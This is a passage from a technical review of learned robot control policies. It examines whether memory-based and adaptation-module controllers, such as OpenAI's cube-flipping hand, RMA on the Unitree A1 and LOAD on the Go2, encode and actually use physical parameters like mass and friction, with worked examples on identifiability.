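The first disturbance reset the LSTM's hidden state without changing the simulated environment. The time per flip rose sharply and then fell again, but the rise was much smaller than the extra time at the start of a trial, and failures stayed close to zero. Akkaya and colleagues explain the smaller rise by the cube's position, which is random at the start of a trial but already good after ten flips. By the same reasoning, some of the 1.6-second reduction in time per flip since the first flip comes from getting the cube into a good position, which would take time even for a policy that knew the physics.

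The second disturbance resampled all the randomized parameters but left the memory and the positions of the hand and cube unchanged. Flip times again rose and then fell, but failures were more likely than after the memory reset. Akkaya and colleagues think the policy kept choosing actions that suited the old physics. If so, this is better evidence than the reset that the policy uses its memory, because outdated information did more harm than no information.

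However, failures might have risen even if the policy made no use of its memory. After ten flips, most of the trials still running have easy physics, and redrawing the physics brings back the hard cases. In the invented example, a policy with no memory would fail about 3.5% of the time at the 11th flip, but 5.5% if the physics changed just before it. A cube that suddenly grows inside a closed grip may also slip out, whatever the memory contains. The first objection applies less to the flip times, because they come only from trials that survived every change of physics.

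Wiping the memory at the moment the physics changes would be a useful further condition. Policies with outdated memories and policies with empty ones would then start from the same positions under the same new physics. If the policies with empty memories failed less often, the outdated memories must have been influencing the hand.

### Breaking a joint

The third disturbance locked a randomly chosen joint of the hand. For comparison, Akkaya and colleagues ran trials in which a joint was locked from the start. In those trials, the policy got faster and failed less often throughout the 50 flips, but it never fully matched its performance with an intact hand.

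When the joint broke partway through, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the policy never fully matched the one that had worked with a broken joint from the start. The web announcement by Akkaya and colleagues describes flip times returning to their previous baseline after disturbances, which is a better result than their paper reports for broken joints.

They offer two explanations. The policy may have "locked in" some information in its memory during the first ten flips, which makes it less able to adjust. Or it may have had less experience of the broken joint than the comparison policy, which was at least ten flips ahead. Wiping the memory when the joint breaks could help decide between them. If old information is getting in the way, the wiped policy should eventually overtake the one that kept its memory. If the policy only lacks experience, wiping should not help.

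The comparison also becomes harder to interpret after the second disturbance, at the 30th flip. If that disturbance breaks another joint while the first stays broken, the hand has two broken joints and the comparison hand has one. The 20 flips between the two disturbances are therefore the fairer test.

### What else is lost with the memory

The slowdown after the reset shows that the policy uses its memory, but not necessarily knowledge of the physics, because the memory also holds information about the grasp and the motion.

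Akkaya and colleagues' block policy, which has the same basic design, receives noisy positions of the fingertips and the block but no velocities. The network therefore needs memory to compare the current observation with earlier ones and tell how fast the block is sliding. Part of the sensor noise also stays fixed for a whole episode, so the memory may have learned to correct for a reading that is always a little too high. Wiping the memory would also remove any such correction.

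Akkaya and colleagues found direct evidence that the memory tracks the hand's movements. They recorded the 1,024 numbers in the cell state over two minutes of handling the cube and grouped the ones that rose and fell together. Four groups matched particular movements, such as flipping the cube back towards the palm. In their web announcement, they add that the dominant group shows in advance whether the hand will spin the cube or turn its top face. The resets came just after a completed flip, so they probably interrupted few movements, but the policy still had to determine again how the cube was moving and what to do next.

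The length of the slowdown suggests what the policy has lost. The network can recover speeds from two or three observations, which takes about a quarter of a second, so losing its speed estimates should mainly affect the next flip. If the slowdown lasts for several flips, the policy has probably lost something that takes longer to relearn. That could be the size of the cube or the friction, but it could also be a sensor correction.

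A better control would be to wipe the memory and then feed the network the observations and actions from the last half second before letting it act. This would restore most of the information about speed and grasp but not the older evidence about the physics. If flips were still slow, the policy must have been relying on something it had learned earlier. Researchers could also reset the memory of a policy trained on fixed physics, which has no physics to relearn, so any slowdown would have to come from losing other information.

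### Editing one parameter

To settle the matter, researchers would need to change only the part of the memory that codes one physical parameter and check that the action changes as that parameter demands. With a linear probe $\hat p = w^\top z + b$, the smallest edit that moves the reading from $\hat p$ to a new value $p'$ is

$$z' = z + \frac{p' - \hat p}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The drone policy of Eschmann and colleagues would be a good candidate for a test that edits the policy's memory, because a linear probe can accurately read the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the 16 numbers in that memory. To accelerate upwards by an extra 1 m/s², a level drone with a ratio of 2 has to add about 5% of its full thrust, while one with a ratio of 4 has to add about 2.5%. So if researchers edited the memory of a drone with a ratio of 2 until the probe read 4, the policy's height corrections should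 become roughly half as large, and the drone would respond too weakly until new observations corrected the memory. An edit of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect.

The prediction has to specify how much the action will change and in which direction, because almost any large disturbance to a memory will change the action. The edit also has to target a quantity that matters for control, which for the drone is the thrust-to-weight ratio, not mass alone.

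Researchers could avoid relying on a probe by swapping the policy's memory between two runs. Using the puck from Peng and colleagues, they could have the arm push a light puck in one run and a heavy one in the other, then swap the memories once the arm and puck were at rest in the same places in both runs. If the policy uses what it has learned about weight, it should now push the light puck too hard and the heavy one too gently. This would also swap everything else in the memory, so a stricter test would swap only the part that tracks weight.

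Unlike a transplant, an edit built from a probe can push the memory into a state that never occurs in normal operation, and the network's response to that state may have nothing to do with how it usually works. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) found a related mismatch in neural networks that forecast time series. In all 63 cases, editing the hidden state at a suitable layer produced the response that a change in the parameter should produce. But when the parameter changed in the input data instead, the hidden state moved in a direction nearly perpendicular to the edit (median cosine 0.028). A successful edit therefore shows that a network can respond correctly to a change in its hidden state, but not that ordinary input produces that change.

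### Edits and transplants in trained policies

Li and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a transplant, using an agent that navigates a 10 × 10 maze and sees only the nine squares around it. The agent normally takes about 250 steps to find the goal and settle into a good route. When they started it with a hidden state copied from a run that had already settled, it took about 50 steps.

They then tested which part of the copied memory mattered. When they kept only the directions in the hidden state that correlate most strongly with the agent's path and replaced the rest with random numbers, the agent still needed only about 50 steps. When they randomized those directions and kept everything else, the agent needed about 250 again. This is much stronger evidence than a probe score because it shows that the directions that predict the behaviour also control it.

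However, the memory in that experiment held a route, and the analysis did not isolate a physical parameter. Copying a state from a different maze would be a useful further test. If the agent then started along the other maze's route, the copied state would have carried specific information about that maze rather than a general readiness to stop exploring.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) copied activations between runs of the robot model MolmoACT2 to locate where the model represents which object the instruction asks for, where each object is, and where the arm should move. It then looked for a small set of features whose adjustment moved the arm's predicted endpoint at least 75% as far as copying the full activations did. The same comparison would suit a test of whether a policy uses its stored estimates of mass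 or friction.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) edited the hidden states of policies that take camera images and written instructions. The method rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, scales a few of them up or down, and adds only the resulting difference back to the original state. Anything the features fail to capture therefore stays unchanged, which reduces the side effects that make a full memory reset hard to interpret. The study measured how the edits affected the robot's behaviour as it carried out its task.

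Two further projects edited a policy's activations to improve or redirect it without retraining. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) trained a second policy that controls a group of robots only by editing the activations of their fixed controller, for example to make four robots form a square of a given size. *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (2026) adjusts the hidden states of policies trained by imitation, using as a reference the hidden states that the same network produces on expert demonstrations.

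None of these edits targeted a dynamics parameter. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that edited or transplanted the part of a control policy's memory that encodes mass, friction or a similar quantity and then checked whether the resulting action fit the physics.

*Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching* (Zhang, Zhang and Mueller, 2026) compares what a drone policy's internal code contains with the policy's actions, but without changing the code. The code summarizes the policy's recent history in eight numbers. The policy's training included the true physics, so it is not surprising that the code contains physical information. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network to turn the code into sets of physical parameters, such as mass, inertia and motor strength, that could have produced it. They then built a conventional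 controller from those parameters and gave it the same recorded flights as the policy.

On a fast figure-eight flight with the real drone, this controller's motor commands correlated at 0.72 with the policy's own. The correlation was 0.08 when the parameters came from a simpler network that gave only one best guess for each code. When the researchers attached an off-centre 100-gram weight, about a tenth of the drone's mass, the code shifted abruptly, and the controller's commands continued to follow the policy's, with a correlation of 0.81. This is what one would expect if the policy acts on the physics in its code. But both controllers responded to the same recorded flight, so the comparison cannot show what the policy would have done with a different code in the same situation. Zhang and colleagues list perturbing the code and running the policy in simulation as future work, mainly to find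 the conditions in which the policy fails.

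## Adaptation modules taught with the true physics

A simulator has the exact mass and friction of every world it generates. Engineers call these values privileged information because the deployed robot does not have them. Peng and colleagues gave them only to the critic that trained their puck-pushing policy. Other designers have used them as a training target, which often produces a better controller. Physical information found inside such a network may be there because the training target required it.

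### A universal policy and an identifier

The explicit system identification that Peng and colleagues argued against came from Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*. They trained the controller's policy network $\pi$, the "universal policy", by reinforcement learning in worlds with randomly drawn parameters $\mu$, and gave it the true $\mu$ each time. In use, the identifier $\phi$ supplies an estimate from the last few states $x$ and controls $u$:

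$$\hat\mu_t = \phi(x_{t-h:t},\, u_{t-h:t-1}), \qquad u_t = \pi(x_t, \hat\mu_t)$$

They trained the identifier on simulated histories $H_i$ by minimising its squared error against the true parameters, $\sum_i \lVert \phi(H_i) - \mu_i \rVert^2$.

The history is only three time steps long ($h = 3$), which can be enough in simple mechanical tasks. Three successive positions give an acceleration, and if a block on a frictionless surface accelerates at 4 m/s² under a force of 2 N, its mass is 0.5 kg.

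The first version performed much worse than the universal policy given the true parameters. The identifier had trained only on histories in which the policy was acting on the right parameters. In use, it made a small error, the policy acted on the wrong value, and the resulting movement was unlike anything in the training data, which led to a larger error. Yu and colleagues fixed this by running the policy on the identifier's own estimates, labelling the new histories with the true parameters and training again. After three to five rounds, the combined controller performed almost as well as the policy given the true parameters. Later adaptation modules use the same fix.

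Yu and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation, on four tasks:

- balancing a double pendulum whose lower pole had an unknown centre of mass
- throwing a block of unknown mass to a height of 2 m
- hopping on a floor of unknown friction
- swinging up a pole of unknown length with an unknown weight at its tip

The hopping robot then ran along a track with a friction coefficient of 0.9, except for a 10-metre stretch where the friction was different. The identifier detected the change, although friction had never changed during a training episode. When Yu and colleagues instead fixed the policy's friction input at 0.9, the robot performed worse. This is a simple version of the memory edit that would be useful in recurrent policies. The identifier affects the policy only through this one number, so holding it at a wrong value showed that the policy's actions depend on it.

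The most surprising result came when Yu and colleagues tested poles up to 1.4 m long and weights up to 1.9 kg, beyond the training limits of 0.8 m and 1.0 kg. In this range, the policy did significantly better with the identifier's estimates than with the true values, so an estimate can be useful to the controller without being accurate. Yu and colleagues suggest that the identifier's changing estimates switched the policy between behaviours it already had. It may also matter that the policy had never received a length above 0.8 m as an input, while the identifier had learned to output values within the training range.

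### Teachers and students

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that had to cross mud, snow and rubble without cameras. They first trained a "teacher" policy in simulation, giving it 71 numbers that the real robot cannot measure. These describe the height and slope of the ground around each foot, which parts of the legs are touching something, the contact forces, the friction under each foot and any outside force pushing on the body. An encoder compresses the 71 numbers into a code $\ell_t$ of 64 numbers, and the rest of the network chooses the action from the code and the ordinary sensor readings.

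A "student" policy then learns to do without the privileged information. It receives the last 100 sensor readings, which cover two seconds, and computes its own code $\hat\ell_t$ and action $\hat a_t$. Its training minimises the difference from the teacher in both:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a_t - \hat a_t \rVert^2 + \lVert \ell_t - \hat\ell_t \rVert^2$$

The student controls the simulated robot during this stage, and the teacher supplies the right code and action for every state the student reaches. The training data therefore include the student's own mistakes, as with Yu and colleagues' identifier.

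Lee and colleagues also tried training a student network with a 0.4-second history directly on the reward. It failed to learn to balance and walk, though the same network learned well from a teacher. They attribute the failure to the sparse training signal. However, they trained it with the settings chosen for the teacher. Siekmann and colleagues' recurrent policies for the two-legged robot Cassie did learn to walk from reward alone. The result shows that a teacher makes training much easier, but not that one is necessary.

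Memory length made little difference on smooth slopes but a large difference on steps, especially when the hind legs reached them. When a sideways force of 50 N acted on the robot for five seconds, the student with two seconds of memory drifted 35.5% less than one that used a single reading. Lee and colleagues also removed the second term of the loss, which trained the student to copy the teacher's code, so that it copied only the teacher's actions. This student performed about as well on slopes and under sideways pushes, but succeeded less often on steps.

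A decoder, much like the probes used on recurrent policies, was trained to reconstruct the teacher's privileged information from the frozen student's code. On a wet whiteboard, the decoded friction fell as soon as the first foot slipped, stayed low while the robot crossed, and rose about two seconds after the robot had returned to normal ground. The delay matches the length of the student's memory, so the estimate probably recovered only when the record of the slipping had dropped out of that memory.

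They then loaded the robot with 10 kg, about 23% of its weight. No payload had appeared in training, and the decoder represented it as a force pushing down on the body. In dense vegetation, it represented a force opposing the motion. The teacher received external forces as input, but not payloads or vegetation, so the decoder could represent the new conditions only in terms of the quantities the teacher had received.

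Lee and colleagues call the reconstruction a strong indicator that the policy builds an internal representation of the environment and uses it to make decisions. The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) gives a similar account of what students gain by imitating such a teacher. The policy does build this representation, but the loss function explicitly trained it to do so. The decoder is no evidence that the policy uses the representation, because decodable information need not affect the actions.

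Better evidence that the policy uses past sensor readings comes from a separate analysis, which measures how strongly the commanded height of a foot responds to small changes in each reading. After a front foot hit a step, the command for that leg's next swing remained sensitive to the joint readings from the moment of the collision. The policy was therefore acting on a past event, although that event gave it information about the shape of the ground and not about a fixed dynamics parameter.

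### Rapid motor adaptation

In rapid motor adaptation, the estimation module outputs only the code, and the walking policy stays fixed. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed the method for the Unitree A1, a relatively cheap four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg.

Training has two phases, both in simulation. The first uses a vector $e_t$ of 17 privileged values: three for the mass of the load and its position, twelve for the strength of the individual motors, one for friction and one for the local height of the ground. An encoder turns these into the extrinsics vector $\ell_t$, a code of eight numbers, and the walking policy receives the code along with the robot's state $x_t$ and its previous action:

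$$\ell_t = \mathrm{enc}(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, \ell_t)$$

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together. The reward encourages walking forward at up to 0.35 m/s and penalises wasted work, hard footfalls, jerky torques and slipping feet. No term in the reward depends directly on $\ell_t$. The training signal passes back through the policy into the encoder, which learns to keep whatever in the 17 values helps the robot walk. If two parameters have the same effect on the robot, the code need not distinguish them. This phase took 1.2 billion simulated steps, about a day on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

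The real robot has no access to $e_t$. In the second phase, Kumar and colleagues therefore froze the policy and the encoder and trained an adaptation module $\phi$ to estimate the code from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat\ell_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}), \qquad \text{minimising } \lVert \hat\ell_t - \ell_t \rVert^2$$

The frozen policy walks using the module's estimates, which are random at the start, while the encoder supplies the correct code for each moment, so the module learns from stumbling as well as from good walking. This training took another 80 million steps, or three hours.

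Half a second of movement can be informative because a joint never goes exactly where the policy sends it. The motor's torque is the gap between the target angle and the actual angle multiplied by a constant, 55 on the real robot, minus a term for the joint's speed. In an invented example, a stationary joint that needs 5.5 N·m of torque to support the body settles 0.1 radians short of its target, and a heavier load that raises the torque to 6.6 N·m widens the gap to 0.12 radians. The history includes both the target and the actual angle. A weak motor could also widen the gap, and for some purposes the policy may not need to know whether the load or the motor is responsible.

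On the robot, the policy runs 100 times a second and uses the latest estimate from the adaptation module, which runs 10 times a second. The module is slower because it processes 50 steps at a time. Kumar and colleagues say the delay does no harm in practice because the extrinsics change slowly compared with the robot's state.

The simulated tests used slightly wider parameter ranges than training did and redrew the parameters with a probability of 1% at each step, or about once a second. The results are averages over three trained policies, with 1,000 episodes each.

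| Controller | Success | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Policy given the true extrinsics vector | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| Robust policy, trained without the vector | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Module that predicts the 17 physical values | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Adaptation switched off | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
| Vector found by trial runs in the test world | 41.7% | 0.95 m |

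The policy given the true physics outperformed the robust policy by 13.8 percentage points, and the adaptation module recovered 11.1 of those points, or about 80%. Frequent changes in physics favour a fast method. Kumar and colleagues also attribute the poor result in the last row to these changes, because the search for a good vector there took 40,000 steps in the test world.

With adaptation switched off, the policy did worse than the robust policy, which was trained without a vector. The policy must therefore have learned to act on the vector and to depend on its accuracy. The module that predicted the 17 physical values used a similar history but had a harder target. Kumar and colleagues conclude that estimating the exact parameters is both difficult and unnecessary.

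The robust policy lacked both the adaptive policy's history and its training with privileged information. The table doesn't include a policy with half a second of history trained on reward alone, which would separate the two effects. Kumar and colleagues did try a single policy that received the history directly. They report unnatural gaits and poor performance in simulation, but give no success rate. The policy would also have run only 10 times a second on the robot's computer, which is too slow.

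In real-world tests, with five trials per condition, the robot carried loads of up to 12 kg, equal to its own weight, with a high success rate, although the loads in training had gone only up to 6 kg. With the adaptation module off, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kg but failed to move forward.

### The oily sheet

Kumar and colleagues then poured oil on a plastic sheet, wrapped the robot's feet in plastic and made it walk across. It succeeded in 90% of runs. For one run, they plotted the first and fifth of the eight numbers in the estimated vector. Both shifted when the robot began to slip, after about two seconds. The robot soon recovered roughly its previous rhythm, with slightly higher knee torques, but the two numbers stayed at their new values while the surface was slippery. In another run, they threw a 5 kg sandbag onto the robot's back. The second and seventh numbers jumped and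 stayed shifted after the gait had recovered.

The adaptation module receives only the last half second of history, so a slip that happened a full second ago cannot affect it directly. The vector must stay shifted because the most recent movements still show signs of the oil. The controller itself may produce some of those signs. The changed vector makes the policy walk with higher torques, and the altered walk then appears in the next half second of history, which could help keep the vector shifted.

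The plots show that the vector responds to the surface, but they only illustrate this response, because they show two selected numbers out of eight. They also don't show that these two numbers caused the recovery. The simulated comparison with adaptation switched off is better evidence of causation, because it involved changing the vector and measuring the result.

### A policy that never meets uncertainty

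A module that minimises squared error learns to output the average of all the codes that fit the history $h$, weighted by their probability:

$$\phi^*(h) = \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid h]$$

The estimated code is correct if the history is clear enough to determine it. If the history is ambiguous, the estimate is a compromise between the possible codes, but the walking policy still uses it as if it were exact, because it was trained only with exact codes.

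The unknown-gain example, where a push $u$ changes the error $x$ by $bu$ and $b$ is equally likely to be 2 or ½, shows how this can hurt performance. A policy trained with the true $b$ learns to push with $u = -x/b$. Before any evidence arrives, an identifier trained on squared error outputs the average value, $b = 1.25$, so the policy pushes with $u = -0.8x$. This leaves −60% of the starting error if $b$ is 2 and +60% if $b$ is ½, so the squared error is 36% of its starting value in both cases. The best fixed gain leaves 26% of the squared error on average. The policy with the identifier therefore does worse on the first push, but it corrects all the remaining error on the second because the first push reveals $b$.

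A recurrent policy trained directly on the randomized task has to act without knowing the true parameters, so it can learn a cautious first push, or a push meant mainly to reveal $b$. A policy that was always given the true values during training and then frozen had no incentive to learn either. This may matter little for the A1, because ordinary walking produces useful evidence within half a second. It would matter more for a robot whose first wrong step ends in a fall, or one that has to make a special movement to identify the parameters it needs.

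### Objects held in the fingertips

*In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Qi, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the Allegro Hand, which had to keep turning an object about a vertical axis using only its fingertips. The hand used no cameras or touch sensors, only the positions of its 16 joints and its own commands. The encoder compressed nine privileged values, including the object's position, size, mass, friction and centre of mass, into a vector of eight numbers. The adaptation module estimated this vector from 30 steps of history, or 1.5 seconds. Shorter histories worked slightly less well, and histories longer than about 30 steps added little benefit.

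They trained only on cylinders, then tested in simulation on the training ranges and on a harder set with wider ranges. A fifth of the objects in the harder set were spheres and cubes. The simulated scores below are average rotation rewards over five trained models. On the real hand, they used six objects heavier than 100 g, including a baseball, several fruits and a cup, with 20 starting grasps and a limit of 30 seconds.

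| Controller | Simulation, training ranges | Simulation, harder set | Real hand: rotation (radians) | Real hand: share of time before a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy given the true values | 233.7 | 165.1 | not possible | not possible |
| Adaptation module | 222.3 | 160.6 | 24.0 | 0.98 |
| Robust policy | 176.1 | 140.8 | 9.7 | 0.72 |
| Module that predicts the physical values | 174.4 | 132.6 | 10.4 | 0.61 |
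| Estimate frozen after the first step | 90.9 | 54.5 | not reported | 0.35 |

The methods rank in nearly the same order as on the A1. On the real hand, the policy with the adaptation module turned the objects about two and a half times as far as the robust policy, which moved slowly and cautiously with every object. The policy with the frozen estimate did very badly, presumably because one reading at the start contains little evidence about mass or friction, and the policy used that poor estimate for the rest of the run. As with the A1, the robust policy saw only the last three time steps, so the comparison does not test how well a policy with a long memory would do if trained from reward alone.

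Qi and colleagues also ran the real hand continuously while changing the object every 30 seconds, which never happened in training. One of the eight numbers rose and fell with the object's diameter, and another was higher for lighter objects. As with OpenAI's cube, size immediately affects the position of the fingers, while mass has a subtler effect on the gap between commanded and actual joint positions. The policy's average torque also rose almost linearly with the object's mass, as expected if the policy used this information, although any controller that reacts to joint errors may apply more torque to a heavier object.

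Training on the reward led the encoder to reserve one number for diameter and another for mass, an arrangement that was not specified in advance. But the encoder received the true diameter and mass as inputs, so only the format of this information emerged from training. The adaptation module then learned to copy the encoder's output.

### Explicit estimates inside a world model

Work from 2025 and 2026 has returned to explicit physical estimates, usually combined with other kinds of memory. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) adds an estimator to DreamerV2, which learns a world model (a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions) and trains its policy on experience generated by that model. An LSTM estimates the hidden parameters, such as friction or mass, from the history. The world model takes these estimates as input, and a second output refines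 them for the policy and the critic. The training loss penalises errors in both estimates.

Byrd and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks, with 2 million training steps each. In two of them, the reward depended on the hidden parameter. For example, a robot arm had to place heavy objects on the left and light ones on the right, which is impossible without information about the mass. The full method averaged 668.6 over the five tasks, against 473.4 for the original DreamerV2. On the sorting task, it scored 554.7 against DreamerV2's 167.6. However, on a task of throwing a ball of unknown mass, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no estimator did best, scoring 945.7 against the full method's 788.6. Byrd and colleagues suspect that the policy had too few steps to estimate the mass, and that the world model's errors built up while the ball was in the air.

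Their ablation tests help distinguish storing information from using it. In one version, the world model's memory was trained to predict the hidden parameter, but the prediction was not passed to the policy. This version averaged 441.6, no better than the original DreamerV2. A version that also passed the prediction to the policy and critic averaged 473.2. Only the version with the separate LSTM estimator did much better.

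Byrd and colleagues explain the first of these results by arguing that the parameter was still somewhat indirect information for the policy, which could not respond to subtle changes in it. Both this and the quality of the estimates probably contributed. The full method came within 5% of the true value in a few steps, while the reduced versions could take more than 500 steps or settle on wrong values. Adding a loss that rewards physical information in a memory does not guarantee better control.

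These experiments included a version of rapid motor adaptation, which averaged only 368.9. This is a weak test of the method, because that version predicted the raw parameters instead of a learned code, and training was limited to 2 million steps, compared with the 1.2 billion that Kumar and colleagues used. Byrd and colleagues expect that this version would be more competitive with more training.

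### One memory for inertia and another for everything else

*LOAD* (Ren, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) combines an estimate taught with the true physics and a memory trained on reward, in a controller that walks the four-legged Unitree Go2 along narrow beams with unknown loads. On a beam, unlike on open ground, a robot that misjudges its load cannot step sideways to recover. The paper cites Rapid Embodiment Adaptation as a recent example of work that relies on explicit estimates. That method infers physical parameters from a short history and enabled a Go2 to adapt to a 5 kg load.

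The controller has two separate GRUs, each with a hidden state of 64 numbers, that receive the same sensor readings, gait timing and commands. The first outputs six numbers and learns only through reinforcement learning. The second outputs ten numbers that describe how the load has changed the torso's mass, centre of mass and rotational inertia, and it learns to match the true values from the simulator. These ten numbers use coordinates that rule out physically impossible values. For example, one is based on half the logarithm of the mass, so any output corresponds to a positive mass. The policy receives both vectors, but Ren and colleagues block gradients from the policy to the second GRU, so the reward does not influence it.

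In a comparison of six versions of the controller, policies with the reward-trained memory learned to cross beams earlier in training, and adding the explicit estimate further improved their success. The controller with both performed nearly as well as a version given the true inertial values. With this controller, the real robot carried a 6 kg load on one side of its body along a beam 10 cm wide, and an evenly spread load of 11 kg along a 15 cm beam.

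The reward-trained memory still improved performance when the policy already had the true inertial values, so it must have supplied something else. It may have helped the policy handle foot friction, joint sensor bias and action delay, which training also varied and the ten inertial numbers do not describe. It may also have helped estimate the body's forward speed, which is missing from the policy's sensor inputs. Ren and colleagues describe what the first GRU retains as task-relevant history, but its output has no labels that would identify its content more specifically.

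Tests with heavier loads than any in training exposed weaknesses in both the estimates and the policy. Ren and colleagues conclude that accurate information about the physics alone is not enough to make a policy extrapolate.

### Trained-in and emergent estimates

Training signals of very different strength can put physical information into a policy's memory. The table lists them from most to least direct.

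| What trains the memory | Examples | What it means if the memory contains the physics |
|---|---|---|
| Error against the true parameters | Yu and colleagues; Byrd and colleagues; the inertial estimator of Ren and colleagues | The history reveals the parameters, and a network can extract them when trained to |
| Error against a code computed from the parameters | Lee and colleagues; Kumar and colleagues; Qi and colleagues | The same, for the part of the physics that the code keeps |
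| Error against the actions of a policy suited to that world | Eschmann and colleagues' drones; the student of Lee and colleagues without the loss on the code | Learning which actions suit each world can be enough |
| Reward, with a critic that receives the parameters | Peng and colleagues' puck; the other memory of Ren and colleagues | Reward can be enough when the critic's judgements depend on the physics |
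| Reward, with no parameters among the inputs | OpenAI's Rubik's cube; Siekmann and colleagues' Cassie | Training for the task in varied worlds can be enough, if untrained or unrandomized networks score lower |

The methods in the first two rows are trained with a loss that can be low only if the output carries physical information. Finding that information in the output therefore confirms that training worked, but it doesn't show that robustness by itself requires an estimate of the physics. For the same reason, the frequent success of adaptation modules does not strengthen the argument based on OpenAI's robot hand, even if the robots' behaviour looks similar.

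The taught modules show that recent history can contain the information about the physics that the emergent cases depend on. An adaptation module computes its output from that history, so the output cannot contain more information about the physics than the history does. If half a second of walking is enough for the module to recover most of the benefit of knowing the true physics, then the information is available to any policy with the same sensors and enough memory, including one trained on reward alone. This argument is limited because the history depends on how the robot moves. Kumar and colleagues' module learned from walks by a policy that already walked well and was already responding to the module's estimate. A policy that shuffles cautiously may produce movements that reveal less about the physics.

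Rapid motor adaptation's two phases also separate how much the policy gains from knowing the physics from how much of that gain remains when the physics must be inferred from the history. A single recurrent network mixes the two together. In simulated tests, knowing the physics raised the success rate by 13.8 points, and inferring it from the history preserved about 80% of that gain. A recurrent policy trained on reward would have to learn how to extract the information and how to use it at the same time, from the same weak signal. Lee's and Kumar's groups both failed to train a policy directly on histories, which suggests how difficult this can be. Liu and colleagues' LocoFormer shows that it is possible with a longer memory and reward that carries over between attempts.

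Ren and colleagues' design would allow a much closer comparison, because its taught memory and reward-trained memory have the same size and receive the same inputs. Researchers could probe the 64 numbers of the reward-trained GRU for the mass and position of the load, and compare the error with that of the taught estimator on the same walks. The test would be fairest with a policy that has only the reward-trained memory, because a policy that already receives an explicit estimate of the load would gain little reward from tracking it in the other memory as well.

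## What policies leave out and where adaptation fails

Training a policy on reward can succeed even if a probe finds no information about mass in the policy's memory. The robot's movements may never have revealed the mass, or the task may not have depended on it. The policy may also have learned one way of moving that works for every load, so it doesn't need the information. Adaptation that works in training can still fail when the physics falls outside the training range or changes partway through a run.

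### Physics that the motion does not reveal

Push a block across a table with a steady force $F$. If the block has mass $m$ and friction coefficient $c$, it accelerates at

$$\ddot x = \frac{F}{m} - c\,g$$

With $g$ = 10 m/s², a 4 N push accelerates a 1 kg block with friction coefficient 0.2 at 4 − 2 = 2 m/s², and a frictionless 2 kg block at the same rate. The two blocks move identically as long as the push stays at 4 N, so every observation is equally probable under both, and by Bayes' rule the odds between them don't change. Any block whose mass $m$ (in kg) and friction coefficient $c$ satisfy $c = 0.4/m - 0.2$ also moves this way, such as a 0.8 kg block with friction coefficient 0.3.

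Pushing with 8 N instead of 4 N distinguishes the blocks, because the first then accelerates at 6 m/s² and the second at 4 m/s², whereas both accelerate at 2 m/s² under 4 N. Subtracting each block's two accelerations removes the friction term, so its mass is the extra force divided by the extra acceleration, which gives 4/(6 − 2) = 1 kg for the first block and 4/(4 − 2) = 2 kg for the second. Letting go also distinguishes them, since the first block slows down and the second keeps gliding.

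A policy that always pushes with 4 N cannot distinguish the blocks, however good its memory, but it may not need to. If the task is to push the block over a line one metre away, either block gets there in one second. The difference matters if the block has to stop on the line, because one block slows down on its own once the push ends and the other doesn't.

Fisher information measures how strongly a small change in the parameters would alter the probability of the observed data. Suppose each acceleration reading has random error with standard deviation 1 m/s². One push then gives this matrix for mass and friction:

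$$\mathcal{I} = \begin{pmatrix} F^2/m^4 & F g/m^2 \\ F g/m^2 & g^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the 1 kg block and a 4 N push, the matrix entries are 16, 40, 40 and 100. The determinant is 16 × 100 − 40 × 40 = 0, so the data give no information about one direction, slightly more mass with slightly less friction. Repeating the push doubles every entry and leaves the determinant at zero. Combining one 4 N push with one 8 N push instead gives entries of 80, 120, 120 and 200 and a determinant of 1,600, so both mass and friction become identifiable.

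*Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes the same kind of matrix for whole robots, and its box-pushing example has a similar ridge along which mass and friction trade off. The paper stresses that many of a robot's physical parameters are weakly observable or impossible to separate. For a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 119 parameters, its method selected 16 that the motion could reveal and distinguish. Those 16 accounted for 53% of the error in predicting how the robot would move.

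A policy that has observed only 4 N pushes could store the block's acceleration, 2 m/s², and so capture everything those pushes reveal about the block, yet a probe for mass would do poorly on it. This may partly explain the weak results of mass probes on OpenAI's hand policies, since whether a cube slips between the fingers depends on the combination of its weight and friction.

### Physics that the task does not need

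OpenAI's researchers explained the same probe results by what each task requires. Their block policy flips the block by tossing it, so it has to avoid using too much force, and the right force depends on the block's mass. Their Rubik's cube policy flips the cube slowly and deliberately to keep the faces aligned. They also suggested that the difficulty of turning the cube's faces depends more on its size than on its mass. On this account, a policy learns to encode a parameter to the extent that knowing it helps with the task. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the results and did not test it.

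Aoyama, Moura and colleagues (2025), in *Poke and Strike*, measured task relevance directly. In their main task, a robot arm strikes a puck towards a target beyond its reach, so it has one attempt. Once the puck leaves the pusher at speed $v$, it travels a distance of about

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2cg}$$

The mass cancels out, but friction matters a great deal. At the ends of the training range, a puck launched at 1 m/s slides one metre if $c$ is 0.05 and 17 cm if $c$ is 0.3.

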